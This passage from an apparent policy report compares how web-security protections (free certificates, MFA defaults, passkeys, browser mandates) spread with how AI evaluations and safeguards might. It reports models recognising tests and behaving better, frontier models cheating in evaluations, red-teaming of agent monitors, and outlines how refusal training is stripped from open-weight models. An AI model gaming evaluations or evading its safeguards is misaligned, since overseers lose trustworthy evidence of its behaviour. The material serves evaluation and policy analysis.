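Inspect also leaves much of the work to its user. Testing an agent safely requires an isolated computer to run unvetted code, a way to track and pay for calls to model providers, and enough computing power to host models that are not available as a service. AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. After two years of building its own, it has published its methods and some of its code as an *Engineering Playbook*. The playbook should save others time, but a company still needs engineers who can use it, whereas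 Certbot needs only an administrator who can run a command.

### Evaluations run by AI agents

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the process. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario, such as an office where the model being tested finds evidence of wrongdoing. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the surroundings over several turns of conversation. A third, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the tested model for behaviour such as deceiving the user or helping with a harmful request.

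Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) shows how much testing automation makes possible. Two auditors each ran every model through 181 scenarios, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. Without automation, someone would have had to write and hold each of those conversations by hand. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

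The scores still need interpretation, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic tried to make the conversations more realistic by adding a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting and by having researchers revise the scenarios by hand. These changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested. The median reduction was 47% with both changes, 37% with the filter alone and 22% with the revised scenarios alone.

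Models also took drastic action on their own initiative less often in the more realistic tests. Researchers who read the transcripts found that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave were less obvious and some models missed them. Anyone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models were safer.

Anthropic also cautions that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on which scenarios the researchers included. A developer can learn that its new model deceives users less often than the last one, but it can't tell from the score alone whether the model is safe enough to release. ACME avoids this problem because it checks whether a token is in the right place, which has a yes-or-no answer.

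People also have to trust the results. Anthropic's comparison put its own Claude Opus 4.5 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at the top. Using judges from three companies gave some protection against favouritism, but a rival might still have doubts. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. The founders of Let's Encrypt chose a nonprofit for similar reasons, but who runs the project matters more for Petri, because readers of its scores depend on the choice of scenarios and judges, whereas a browser can check a certificate itself.

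### Open safeguard models

Some safeguards are free to download too. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a model that a deployer can run alongside its chatbot to label each message and answer safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. The deployer then doesn't have to pay to train its own filter, which most small companies could not afford.

A company that downloads a safety filter still has to pay for a second model to process every exchange, and it has to decide what should happen when the filter flags one. General-purpose lists of hazards also fit some products badly. An insurer's claims assistant needs to discuss injuries and violent crime, so a strict filter could block many honest customers. The insurer has to test the filter on realistic claims and adjust it, and downloading the filter doesn't shorten that work.

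### What an evaluation costs to run

Issuing one more certificate costs Let's Encrypt almost nothing. Running one more evaluation uses about as much computing as the last, and developers release new models often. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, collects prices for tests that mostly measure capability:

| Test | Approximate cost |
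|---|---|
| One language model on 42 sets of tasks, 2022 prices | $85 to $10,926 |
| One agent on a benchmark of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| One agent that tries to replicate 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | $40,000 |
| The same nine models and benchmarks, eight runs each | $320,000 |

Tests made up of fixed questions have become much cheaper. Models tend to differ on a small share of the questions, so researchers were able to cut one benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Cutting questions works poorly for testing agents, since each task may involve a long series of actions. The best available method cuts the cost of those tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

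Agents are also inconsistent, so a single run is misleading. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when measured by consistency over eight attempts. A company that wants to know whether an agent will handle customers reliably has to pay for repeated runs, which raises the bill from $40,000 to $320,000.

Spending more does not guarantee a better answer. In a test of web browsing, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. Benchmarks can also contain mistakes that more computing will not reveal, so somebody has to read the logs to catch them. In the original version of a customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

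Safety tests of Petri's kind may be cheaper. The nine-model comparison involved 21,730 attempts, at an average of just under $2 each. At that rate, Petri's 362 conversations would cost roughly $670 per model, plus fees for the judges. This is a rough estimate because the conversations may be longer or shorter than the benchmark tasks, but it suggests that the computing bill would not stop many deployers. Paying people to choose scenarios and interpret transcripts would cost far more.

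Thorough testing for dangerous abilities is harder to make free. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly may cost millions of dollars a year. It also points out that a capability becomes much cheaper to use soon after it first appears. An expensive test today can therefore warn of what many more people will be able to do later. The public gets most of the benefit of that warning, which is a reason for the public to help pay for the testing.

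The Hugging Face article warns that universities, journalists and government institutes may be unable to afford independent tests, leaving only developers able to check their own products. It proposes, in part, to stop paying for the same test several times. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same benchmark on the same model because earlier testers published only a final score. The Every Eval Ever project offers a common format for detailed results and can convert Inspect logs into it. Sharing results would make evaluation more like Let's Encrypt, where one organisation's spending serves everybody. It would help least with new models, which nobody has tested yet, and with a deployer's finished product, which nobody else has any reason to test.

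### Testing by government institutes

Governments can also pay for the testing directly. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. AISI's red team has also attacked the systems that frontier developers use to monitor their own AI agents. Developers get expert scrutiny without hiring the experts, and it comes from an institute with no product to sell.

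The developer may still have to provide engineers to answer questions and, for the most informative tests, access to a version of the model without its safety measures. If it waits for the results before releasing the model, the delay may matter more to it than the price of the tests.

Test results are getting harder to judge. In July 2026 AISI reported that frontier models had cheated in its evaluations. A model that cheats can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so evaluators have to examine how it reached its answers.

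That examination takes specialists' time for every model, so a public institute would need many more staff to test a hundred times as many models. Let's Encrypt, by contrast, could add a hundred million websites without hiring in proportion. Even a well-funded institute is likely to concentrate on the most capable models, and the insurer with a claims assistant will have to pay for its own testing.

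## Turning protection on by default

A default applies unless someone changes it, whereas a mandate requires customers to comply or leave. If a company's sign-in system turns on MFA by default, the company's administrator can usually turn it off but its employees cannot, so the same setting is a default for the administrator and a mandate for everyone else.

Free tools do little for people who never look for them. Let's Encrypt reached most small websites only because hosting companies installed its certificates without being asked. The same pattern is better documented for MFA, because several large companies first offered it, then turned it on by default, and published some of the results.

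### Offering MFA

For years the big consumer services put MFA in their settings menus and recommended it, but few users turned it on. *Account Security*, published by X (formerly Twitter), reports that 2.6% of the network's active users had two-factor authentication in the second half of 2021, up from 2.5% in the previous report. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) cites rates of less than 1% for Dropbox in 2016 and less than 10% for Google in 2018.

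Golla and colleagues also tested whether better prompts would help, in controlled experiments on American Facebook users who had not turned on two-factor authentication. Each person saw one version of a prompt at the top of their news feed, and the researchers counted how many clicked the button to begin enrolling. The main experiment divided about 697,000 users among nine prompts, which combined three headlines with three explanations.

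A headline presenting security as the user's responsibility raised the odds of a click by 33% compared with a neutral one. Explaining that Facebook would ask for a code for logins from unfamiliar devices raised them by 28%. Promising that setup took only a few minutes made no difference, and neither did a headline presenting security as Facebook's responsibility. Later experiments kept the best wording and changed the design. Adding the user's first name increased clicks by 26%, covering the whole news feed until the user responded increased them by 22%, and placing a grey "Not Now" button beside the blue "Turn On" button increased them by 11%.

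These gains are large in relative terms, but only about one user in 100 clicked on the plainest prompt. Even if all five improvements multiplied together, which nobody tested, only about three in 100 would click. Users who clicked still had to complete enrolment, although the designs that drew more clicks also produced more enrolments. Three months later, 95.2% of those who enrolled still had two-factor authentication turned on, a higher share than among people who had turned it on without a prompt.

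### Switching MFA on

Microsoft has the most useful record because it tried one approach after another on the same kind of customer, the organisations that use its sign-in service. Each organisation has its own separate area of the service, called a tenant, with an administrator who controls the settings. Microsoft reported the share of monthly users who signed in with MFA at each stage:

| Period | What Microsoft did | MFA use by the end |
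|---|---|---|
| Up to 2017 | Ran promotional campaigns and offered MFA in a commercial product | 0.7% |
| 2018–2019 | Made MFA free for every customer | 1.8% |
| 2019–2022 | Turned it on by default for new tenants | Over 25% |
| 2022–2023 | Began turning it on for existing tenants | Just over 37% |

Making MFA free raised adoption by about one percentage point in a year. Microsoft estimated that at this rate it would take another 50 years for everyone to use MFA, though the arithmetic gives a figure closer to 90. Price was clearly not the main obstacle. Administrators were short of staff, had long lists of other work and worried that users would complain.

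Microsoft introduced this default, called security defaults, in October 2019. Administrators must use MFA every time they sign in. Other users must register for MFA, and Microsoft then asks them for the second proof when the location, device or task makes it necessary. More than 80% of new tenants left the setting on. The pandemic also raised MFA use in this period by changing how people worked, so the default explains only part of the rise to 25%. By 2023, security defaults accounted for more than half of all MFA use on the service.

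Extending default protection to older tenants was riskier, since a sudden change could lock out existing users. Weinert (2022) describes Microsoft's approach in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*. Microsoft began with tenants that had never changed their security settings and did not use older software that would stop working. It emailed the administrators, and later showed them a prompt at sign-in that let them accept at once, postpone for up to 14 days or opt out. Once the setting was on, users had another 14 days to register.

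More than 94% of these tenants kept it, though Microsoft had picked the customers least likely to object. Some of those that refused may also have been better protected than those that accepted, because a tenant has to leave security defaults to write its own, stricter rules. In 2023 Microsoft introduced ready-made policies for tenants like these. Each policy first runs for 90 days in a mode that only records what it would have done, so administrators can see who would have trouble and exempt accounts or disable the policy before it takes effect.

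Microsoft reported that tenants with security defaults had 80% fewer account compromises than tenants without them. The company did not assign the setting at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Security defaults also block older sign-in methods that cannot handle MFA, which accounts for an unknown part of the benefit.

In 2021 Google announced in *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* that it would automatically enrol 150 million more users of personal accounts in its version of MFA by the end of the year. For most people this meant tapping a prompt on their phone. Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had passed 150 million, and that account compromises among those users had fallen by 50%. Kim gives no comparison group, so other security changes that Google made in those months may explain part of the fall. Asking people to enrol would have reached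 far fewer of them, since at the Facebook response rate Google would have had to ask several billion people to get 150 million.

Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, changed its MFA default after attacks on its customers in 2024. The attackers targeted more than 100 customer environments that had no MFA, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That July, Snowflake began prompting users to enrol. They could dismiss the prompt, but it returned three days later, SC Media UK's *Mandatory MFA Added by Snowflake* reported. From October, people who signed in to new accounts with a password had to enrol by default. Snowflake planned to extend the rule from April 2025 to existing accounts whose administrators had not set their own policy.

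Snowflake's default exempted trial accounts, as well as programs that sign in without a person, which cannot approve a sign-in on a phone. Snowflake does not seem to have published how many customers kept the default. It soon decided that a default was not enough, and its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules compulsory MFA for every human user by October 2026.

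No company appears to have run a randomised trial comparing an offer of MFA with MFA on by default, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the gap, from a few per cent to more than 80%, is so wide that differences between the customers are unlikely to explain most of it. Judging by the retention figures, inertia also seems to work in both directions. Facebook users rarely turned protection on and rarely turned it off again, and most Microsoft administrators left the setting as they found it.

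### Passkeys

Most accounts that could have a passkey do not have one. The *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (FIDO Alliance, 2025) reports that, on average, 93% of accounts at the participating companies were eligible for a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. The Index draws on a confidential survey of nine alliance members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok, which had offered passkeys for one to three years. Companies that adopted passkeys early and agreed to share data probably have higher rates than most.

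Users who lack passkeys are missing a faster and more reliable way to sign in. According to the FIDO Alliance, passkey sign-ins took 8.5 seconds on average and succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 31.2 seconds and 63% for other methods. IT staff tend to assume that these advantages will persuade people. In a survey of 200 professionals that the consultancy Liminal published alongside the Index, 89% expected more than half of their users to opt in after a prompt. The nine companies in the Index had reached 36% adoption, despite a head start of up to three years.

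When it introduced its 2026 Index, the alliance claimed that passkeys had moved from deployment to adoption. Its survey that year offers some support. About 90% of consumers had heard of passkeys, and 68% of organisations with at least 500 employees were introducing them for staff or already had. The survey also found that 75% of consumers had enabled a passkey, but it counts people and the Index counts accounts, so this does not show that enrolment had doubled from 36%.

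Two recent changes reduce the need for users to decide. One is automatic passkey creation, which Google (2025) added to Chrome on desktop computers in version 136. When a user signs in to a site with a password saved in Chrome's password manager, the site can ask the password manager to create a passkey in the background. If that works, the user sees a notification and can sign in with the passkey from then on. If it fails, the user sees nothing. Apple's browser and password manager support the same feature, according to Google's *Help users adopt passkeys more seamlessly*. Support in other password managers depends on the maker.

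Users can turn off automatic passkey creation in Chrome's settings, but websites have to opt in by adding the request to their code. If a shop doesn't add it, its customers are left with passwords. After a passkey is created, the old password still works as a fallback that attackers can target, so automatic enrolment improves adoption figures faster than it improves security.

The other change removes the password. Microsoft's *Pushing passkeys forward* (2025) announced that new personal accounts would be passwordless by default. New users choose another way to sign in and never have to create a password, and existing users can delete theirs. Microsoft also changed its sign-in page, which used to list every available method and now selects the best one on the account. A user with both a password and one-time codes is asked for a code, then invited to create a passkey, and at the next sign-in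 is asked for the passkey.

In Microsoft's experiments, changing only the order of users' sign-in options reduced password use by more than 20%. Some users moved to one-time codes, which a fake page can still capture, so not all of that drop was a move to strong protection. Microsoft says it will remove passwords altogether once few people use them.

### Chrome's HTTPS setting

Chrome made its strictest HTTPS setting the default only after nearly the whole web had adopted HTTPS. The setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", makes the browser try HTTPS for every site. If a site does not support it, Chrome asks the user's permission before loading the insecure version. Google introduced the setting in 2022 as an option that users had to find and turn on.

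Chrome already put a "Not secure" label beside the address of an insecure page. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, point out that the label appears after the connection, when an attacker may already have seen or changed the data. Many sites also still receive visitors over HTTP and forward them to a secure page too quickly for any label to appear, and an attacker on the network can intercept the visitor first.

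Asking permission solves that problem but can irritate people. In 2015, when less than half of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, a warning before every insecure page would have made the browser almost unusable. Thompson and colleagues calculated that by 2025 the warning would have appeared on about one page load in 50, which was still too many. Chrome therefore does not repeat the warning for insecure sites that the user visits regularly, and by default it does not warn about private addresses, which only someone on the same local network could attack.

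The team then tested the setting on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Google planned to turn the setting on in Chrome 147, in April 2026, for more than a billion people who had already chosen the browser's enhanced protection against dangerous sites. By 21 October it was on for everyone.

Early results from the full launch were better than those from the test. Nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and less than 1% saw three or more, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). After a user approves a site, Chrome asks again only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks. Users can also turn the warnings off. Google says that no other browser had made such warnings the default for all users.

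The setting also affects website owners, who cannot turn it off for their visitors. Before the launch, the Chrome team contacted the companies responsible for the largest number of insecure page loads. Many could switch to HTTPS fairly easily but had never paid attention to it, like the administrators who never turned on MFA.

### Safeguards that come with AI products

AI developers and cloud companies set defaults as well, and the person who can refuse them differs from one safeguard to another.

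| Safeguard | What happens if nobody acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in a hosted model | The model declines some requests in every product built on it | The developer; deployers can adjust it within limits |
| Cloud content filter | On some services, software screens each prompt and answer | The deployer, sometimes only with the provider's approval |
| Agent permissions | The agent asks before taking risky actions | The user, or an employer that controls the settings |
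| Any safeguard on a downloaded model | Refusal training still works, but no filter runs unless somebody adds one | Whoever runs the copy |

Refusal training is the hardest of these for a deployer to avoid, because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A deployer gets this protection without doing anything, as a Wix customer gets HTTPS, and cannot remove it while the model stays on the developer's servers. The deployer can instruct the model to be stricter, or to be more permissive about subjects that the developer leaves to the deployer's judgement. Some developers also let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. This can weaken its refusals, even if the customer is training it for something harmless, such as writing better insurance letters.

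Cloud content filters, which run separately from the model, resemble Microsoft's security defaults more closely. Microsoft has applied filters by default to the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure cloud service. Deployers have been able to adjust how strict the filters are, but have needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Llama Guard is free but does nothing until a deployer installs it, and Microsoft's experience in 2018 suggests that few busy deployers will.

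By default, AI agents that can run commands or edit files on a user's computer often describe what they want to do and wait for approval. Users can usually approve one action, approve all actions of that type, or turn off the questions entirely, so the people most annoyed by the questions decide whether to keep them.

Chrome's engineers spent years making sure that a typical user would see less than one warning a week. A coding agent can ask for permission several times in a few minutes, usually for harmless actions. Golla and colleagues warn that people tire of repeated, similar prompts and stop paying attention, and they cite research suggesting that people used to approving sign-in requests on their phones may approve a malicious one by accident. Users of an agent that asks about everything could therefore start approving everything, or switch the questions off. Developers could borrow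 Chrome's approach and have agents ask only about actions that are unusual or hard to undo, but software can recognise an insecure connection much more reliably than a dangerous command.

There is little public evidence about how often deployers keep these defaults. Microsoft stores the MFA setting on its own servers, so it knows that 94% of its existing tenants kept MFA. Cloud companies that host AI models must hold similar records for their content filters, but none seems to have published the share of deployers that keep, loosen or remove them. The high retention rates for MFA suggest that many deployers would leave a filter alone, but there is good reason to expect lower rates for filters. MFA takes a user a few seconds, whereas a badly fitting filter can stop a product such as the insurer's claims assistant from working.

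Even an accurate count of deployers that kept the original filter could understate how many are protected. A hospital might turn off a general filter because it had built a better one for medical conversations, just as some Microsoft tenants turned off security defaults to use stricter rules.

### Open weights

Defaults are much weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own equipment. Leaving out a separate filter takes no skill. Refusal training comes with the download, but people can remove that too. One way is to train the model further on examples in which it answers requests it used to refuse, which takes far less computing than the original training. Another is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppress it. Neither method requires the developer's permission, and the developer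 may never learn that someone has used it.

Only one person has to remove a model's protection, because the modified model is a file they can share with thousands of people who want the protection gone but could not have removed it themselves. Let's Encrypt and Certbot spread protection in a similar way, by letting a few engineers secure millions of websites.

Developers also cannot correct a default in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Microsoft introduced security defaults in 2019 and was able to extend them three years later to tenants created before then, because it ran the service for all of them. Google turned on Chrome's warnings through an ordinary update. A developer that finds a flaw in a published model's refusal training can release a better version, but people can keep using the old one indefinitely.

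How much this matters depends on whom the safeguard is meant to stop. Defaults work on people who are busy or indifferent, as many deployers of open models are. A small company that downloads a model to answer customers' questions has no reason to remove its refusals, and will probably keep them for the same reason that tenants kept MFA. But an administrator who turns off MFA mainly endangers their own organisation, while someone who removes a model's refusals may be the person the developer wanted it to refuse, and a default would delay that person only slightly.

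Two measures are somewhat harder to get around. Many users of open models rent them from a cloud service instead of running them at home, and the service can apply its own filter by default, although a determined user can go elsewhere. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, one of the safeguards that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists. Disabling the model's refusals does not supply the missing knowledge, so anyone who wants it has to find the material and train the model on it.

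## Rules set by platforms and other gatekeepers

Gatekeepers are organisations that control access to something others need. People can refuse a default, but a gatekeeper can shut out anyone who does not follow its rules. Browser makers, online services and large retailers all set such rules, which are known as platform mandates.

In the adoption rule set out earlier, a mandate adds a penalty, *g*, for staying out. A rough estimate of its size is

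*g* = *p* × *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the gatekeeper notices that an organisation has broken the rule, *q* is the chance that the gatekeeper then refuses access, and *L* is what the organisation loses if refused. *L* is large when the organisation can reach many of its customers only through the gatekeeper. *q* depends on how much the gatekeeper would lose by refusing, since a company rarely wants to turn away a good customer.

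Suppose that complying with a rule costs a firm $20,000 and losing access would cost it $100,000. If the gatekeeper notices every violation and always acts, the penalty is $100,000, so the firm complies. If it notices half of violations and acts on a third of those, the expected penalty is less than $17,000, and the firm saves money on average by ignoring the rule.

Browsers are well placed to enforce security rules because they reach nearly everyone who uses the web, inspect a site's certificate on every secure connection, and can automatically refuse a bad one without losing income from the site.

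### Browser features and certificate lifetimes

Under a specification called Secure Contexts, browsers offer their more powerful features only to pages loaded over HTTPS. In 2016, for example, Chrome stopped giving insecure pages a visitor's location, so a delivery site that relied on location had to switch to HTTPS. The change did not affect sites that published only text. Kerschbaumer and colleagues say the specification put pressure on site operators, but do not measure its effect separately from that of free certificates. They think search engines also helped by ranking HTTPS sites higher.

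Browser makers have put more of their pressure on certificate authorities (CAs), which are few enough to contact one by one. The two groups agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which website owners have no vote. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and a majority of those cast by browser makers.

In 2019 a Google engineer proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about a year. At the time, a certificate authority (CA) could rely on an 825-day-old check of a domain to issue a certificate that lasted another 825 days, so a mistake might take four and a half years to disappear. All seven browser and software makers voted in favour, but the CAs voted 20 to 11 against and the proposal failed (CA/Browser Forum, 2019, *Ballot SC022v2*). Entrust Datacard, a CA, objected that the dangers were hypothetical, that nobody had produced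 a thorough security analysis, and that customers disliked the idea (Bailey, 2019, *Ballot SC22*). At another CA, DigiCert, 81% of the customers who answered a survey opposed the change, and 70% had no automation for replacing certificates.

Apple then imposed the limit alone. Wilson (2020), in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, told CAs that Apple's devices would accept certificates issued from 1 September 2020 only if they lasted 398 days or less. Helme, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, put the share of Apple's Safari browser at around 18%, and found that a quarter of about 529,000 popular sites had certificates that exceeded the new limit.

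An 18% share was enough because Apple could punish the CAs as well as reject their certificates. *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, a message to the forum's mailing list, assumed that an overlong certificate would simply fail on Apple devices. Other members pointed out that Apple would treat issuing one as a breach of policy, for which it could stop trusting the CA entirely. Selling a two-year certificate, even to a customer with no interest in Safari users, would therefore have put a CA's whole business at risk. Apple also took little risk with its own users, because existing certificates kept working.

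The 398-day limit later became the forum's own rule, and in 2025 Apple proposed shortening it much further. New certificates can last at most 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. CAs will also have to recheck control of a domain every 10 days, instead of relying on one check for up to 398 days. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 CAs voted in favour, 5 abstained and, this time, none voted against. All four browser makers voted in favour.

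Six of the CAs that had rejected a one-year limit in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted for the 47-day limit. They may have changed their minds because automation had spread and this proposal gave customers four years to prepare. They may also have preferred a negotiated timetable to a fight, because they had learned in 2020 that a browser maker could overrule them. The votes alone don't show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

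Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* reproduces statements from several of the abstainers. IdenTrust saw little security benefit in shorter lifetimes for certificates that also vouch for an organisation's identity. Two Japanese CAs worried about whether their customers could adapt in time or what it would cost them. TWCA, from Taiwan, feared that site owners who failed to automate renewal would go back to unencrypted HTTP, because browsers showed a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a small label for having none. Helme thought this far-fetched. Chrome has since begun asking permission by default before it opens an insecure site, which removes much of that incentive.

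The deadlines are already changing what certificate authorities sell. DigiCert cut its maximum certificate lifetime to 199 days on 24 February 2026, 19 days before it had to.

### The P-256 deadline

Google gave 102 days' notice of its latest rule, compared with almost four years for the 47-day limit. On 3 December 2026, the Chrome security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that the browser would stop trusting CA keys of a type called ECDSA P-256 from 15 March 2027.

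ECDSA P-256 is a method of signing data with elliptic-curve keys. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out a certificate authority's private key from its public one, which would let an attacker forge a certificate for any site. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, reports that Google had already set itself a 2029 target for moving to quantum-resistant encryption.

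The rule works through the chain of signatures that a browser follows, from the site's certificate up to a CA it trusts. If any CA in that chain has a P-256 key, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. A site owner has to:

1. check the type of every CA key in the site's chain;
2. if one is P-256, ask the CA or hosting company for a certificate from a CA with a different type of key;
3. install the new certificate before 15 March.

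Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) notes that the requirement does not cover the key on a site's own server. Google urges site owners to replace that key too, and to adopt a quantum-resistant way of agreeing session keys, but Chrome will not block sites that do neither. The only mandatory change is therefore one that CAs and hosting companies can make for most of their customers. Google says it has contacted every CA with affected keys. Let's Encrypt says its elliptic-curve CA keys are already a longer, 384-bit type.

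Shorter certificates make such a deadline easier to meet. A 90-day certificate issued on the day of the announcement expires on 3 March, so its owner's software will replace it in time, provided the CA has changed its keys. A 200-day certificate issued the same day lasts until June, so somebody has to remember to replace it early. The 2025 ballot gave the need to change encryption methods quickly as one reason for shorter lifetimes.

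Google has not said how many sites the change affects, and the result will not be known until March. The number of sites still showing the warning will mostly depend on how many owners manage certificates by hand.

### Compulsory MFA

An online service can be a gatekeeper for its own customers, as Snowflake became when it decided to require MFA instead of only making it the default.

This kind of mandate is easy to enforce. Every sign-in passes through Snowflake's servers, so the company can see who has used a second factor. It can block one person until they enrol without cancelling a profitable contract, and a customer with years of data on the service is unlikely to leave over the inconvenience. Enforcement gives Snowflake near-complete adoption among the people the rule covers, but they will tend to pick the easiest method allowed, which may be a phone prompt that a fake site can exploit.

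### Model providers and the companies that build on them

In AI, the closest equivalent is a developer that sells access to its model. A deployer's software sends text to the developer's servers through an API and receives the model's replies, so the developer can set conditions, read the traffic and close the deployer's account.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit any use that would exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18. After the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found in November 2025 that a talking teddy bear called Kumma explained how to light matches and discussed sex, OpenAI suspended the toy's Singaporean maker, FoloToy. OpenAI told NPR that the rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025).

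FoloToy put the bear back on sale that month after a one-week safety audit, but accounts differ on whether it had regained access to OpenAI's models. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that FoloToy's web portal again offered customers OpenAI models. However, AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI models, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

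Both versions are discouraging. If the toymaker came back under a new account, OpenAI failed to notice. If it moved to ByteDance, OpenAI enforced its rule but FoloToy lost little, because another company was ready to supply a model. The suspension may still have done some good, since FoloToy dropped the older model that gave the worst answers and says it strengthened its filters. But the bad publicity could have led to the same changes.

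Providers also do little to find out who their customers are. In 2026 PIRG tried to sign up as a developer with five of them, as Landymore describes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. Google bans the use of its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys whose sellers claimed to use those models.

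Those sellers may be lying, and a short sign-up form does not rule out later checks. OpenAI says it runs software to detect harm to minors across its API. But a provider that does not ask about a product has to infer its purpose from the conversations, and a child's conversation with a toy may look much like an adult's request for a bedtime story.

Better checks would take little effort. A deployer usually sends the model standing instructions, such as "you are a friendly bear talking to a five-year-old", and a provider could search these for signs that a product is meant for children. It could also ask for test results before allowing such a product. The provider would lose some sales, though, and a rival might accept the customer. OpenAI has said that toy companies are responsible for keeping minors safe from unsuitable content.

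### Retailers and app stores

Amazon applied a stricter rule in late 2026. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that brands must get approval before selling AI toys there and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The child advocacy group Fairplay said Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands but missed a few. AI companions for adults stayed on sale.

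Amazon acted after two years of PIRG tests and a letter from more than 150 groups and experts. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) covers a separate NBC News test in which a plush cat described executions and gang rape. It is hard to say how much of Amazon's decision was voluntary, because New York and California had just passed temporary bans on many of these toys, and Amazon would soon have had to stop selling them in two of its largest American markets.

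Walmart says it blocks AI toys marketed to children unless they meet its certification requirements. eBay, which received the same letter as Amazon, had not adopted such a rule by early December, so a manufacturer that Amazon turns away can still find buyers.

The removals also affected more careful companies. Miko, whose toys Amazon took down, says PIRG named it as the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. PIRG's researchers found that the Miko 3 robot had improved since earlier tests. If Amazon's approval process later readmits toys from more careful companies and keeps out the rest, safety testing will pay for itself in sales, but if the process stays closed or arbitrary, manufacturers will have little reason to spend money on testing.

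A retailer also has trouble detecting breaches of its rules after it approves a product. A toy with loose parts will still have them next month, but an AI toy usually depends on a model running on somebody else's servers, which can change. FoloToy's portal let customers choose which model powered the bear. Amazon could approve a well-behaved toy whose maker later switched to a cheaper model, and the toy would look the same.

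App stores have the same difficulty. Google's store has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output inside the app. Its reviewers can check that the reporting button exists much more easily than they can find out what the app will generate across many conversations. In December 2026 the European Commission was pressing Apple, Google and Meta to explain what they were doing about tools that make sexual deepfakes without consent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news aggregator. This suggests that regulators think these companies can restrict such tools and are not yet satisfied that they do.

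### Cloud services, model hubs and large customers

Cloud companies that resell models can attach their own conditions. Microsoft, for example, requires deployers to get approval before turning off its content filters. The cloud company runs the filters, so it knows at once if a customer has switched them off. The rule does not cover whether the deployer has tested the finished product.

Model hubs, the websites from which people download models, have less control. Hugging Face, the largest, lets publishers make users accept conditions before downloading, and it can remove a model. But it cannot see what people do with a copy, and users can post a removed model elsewhere. A hub could still require publishers to include test results with popular models, which would at least inform careful deployers.

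A large customer, such as a bank, can refuse to buy a model without evidence of testing. It has a direct interest in the results, and it can ask for more than a small shop can because the developer wants its business. But customers don't always want more caution, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over guardrails showed, so government purchasing rules can push developers toward more caution or less.

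### Why frontier developers face no browser

All these gatekeepers mainly constrain deployers. Frontier developers, whose models carry the largest risks, reach most of their users through their own apps, websites and APIs. A browser can check that the connection to a chatbot's site is secure, but not whether anyone tested the model. An app store could remove a chatbot's app, but people could still use the chatbot on the web.

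Frontier developers depend on the few companies that can rent or sell them chips at the scale they need. A large cloud company could, for example, write into its contracts that it will not host a new model until an outside evaluator has tested it for dangerous abilities. Apple's success with 18% of browser users suggests that one supplier might be enough to impose such a condition, if the developer could not easily replace it.

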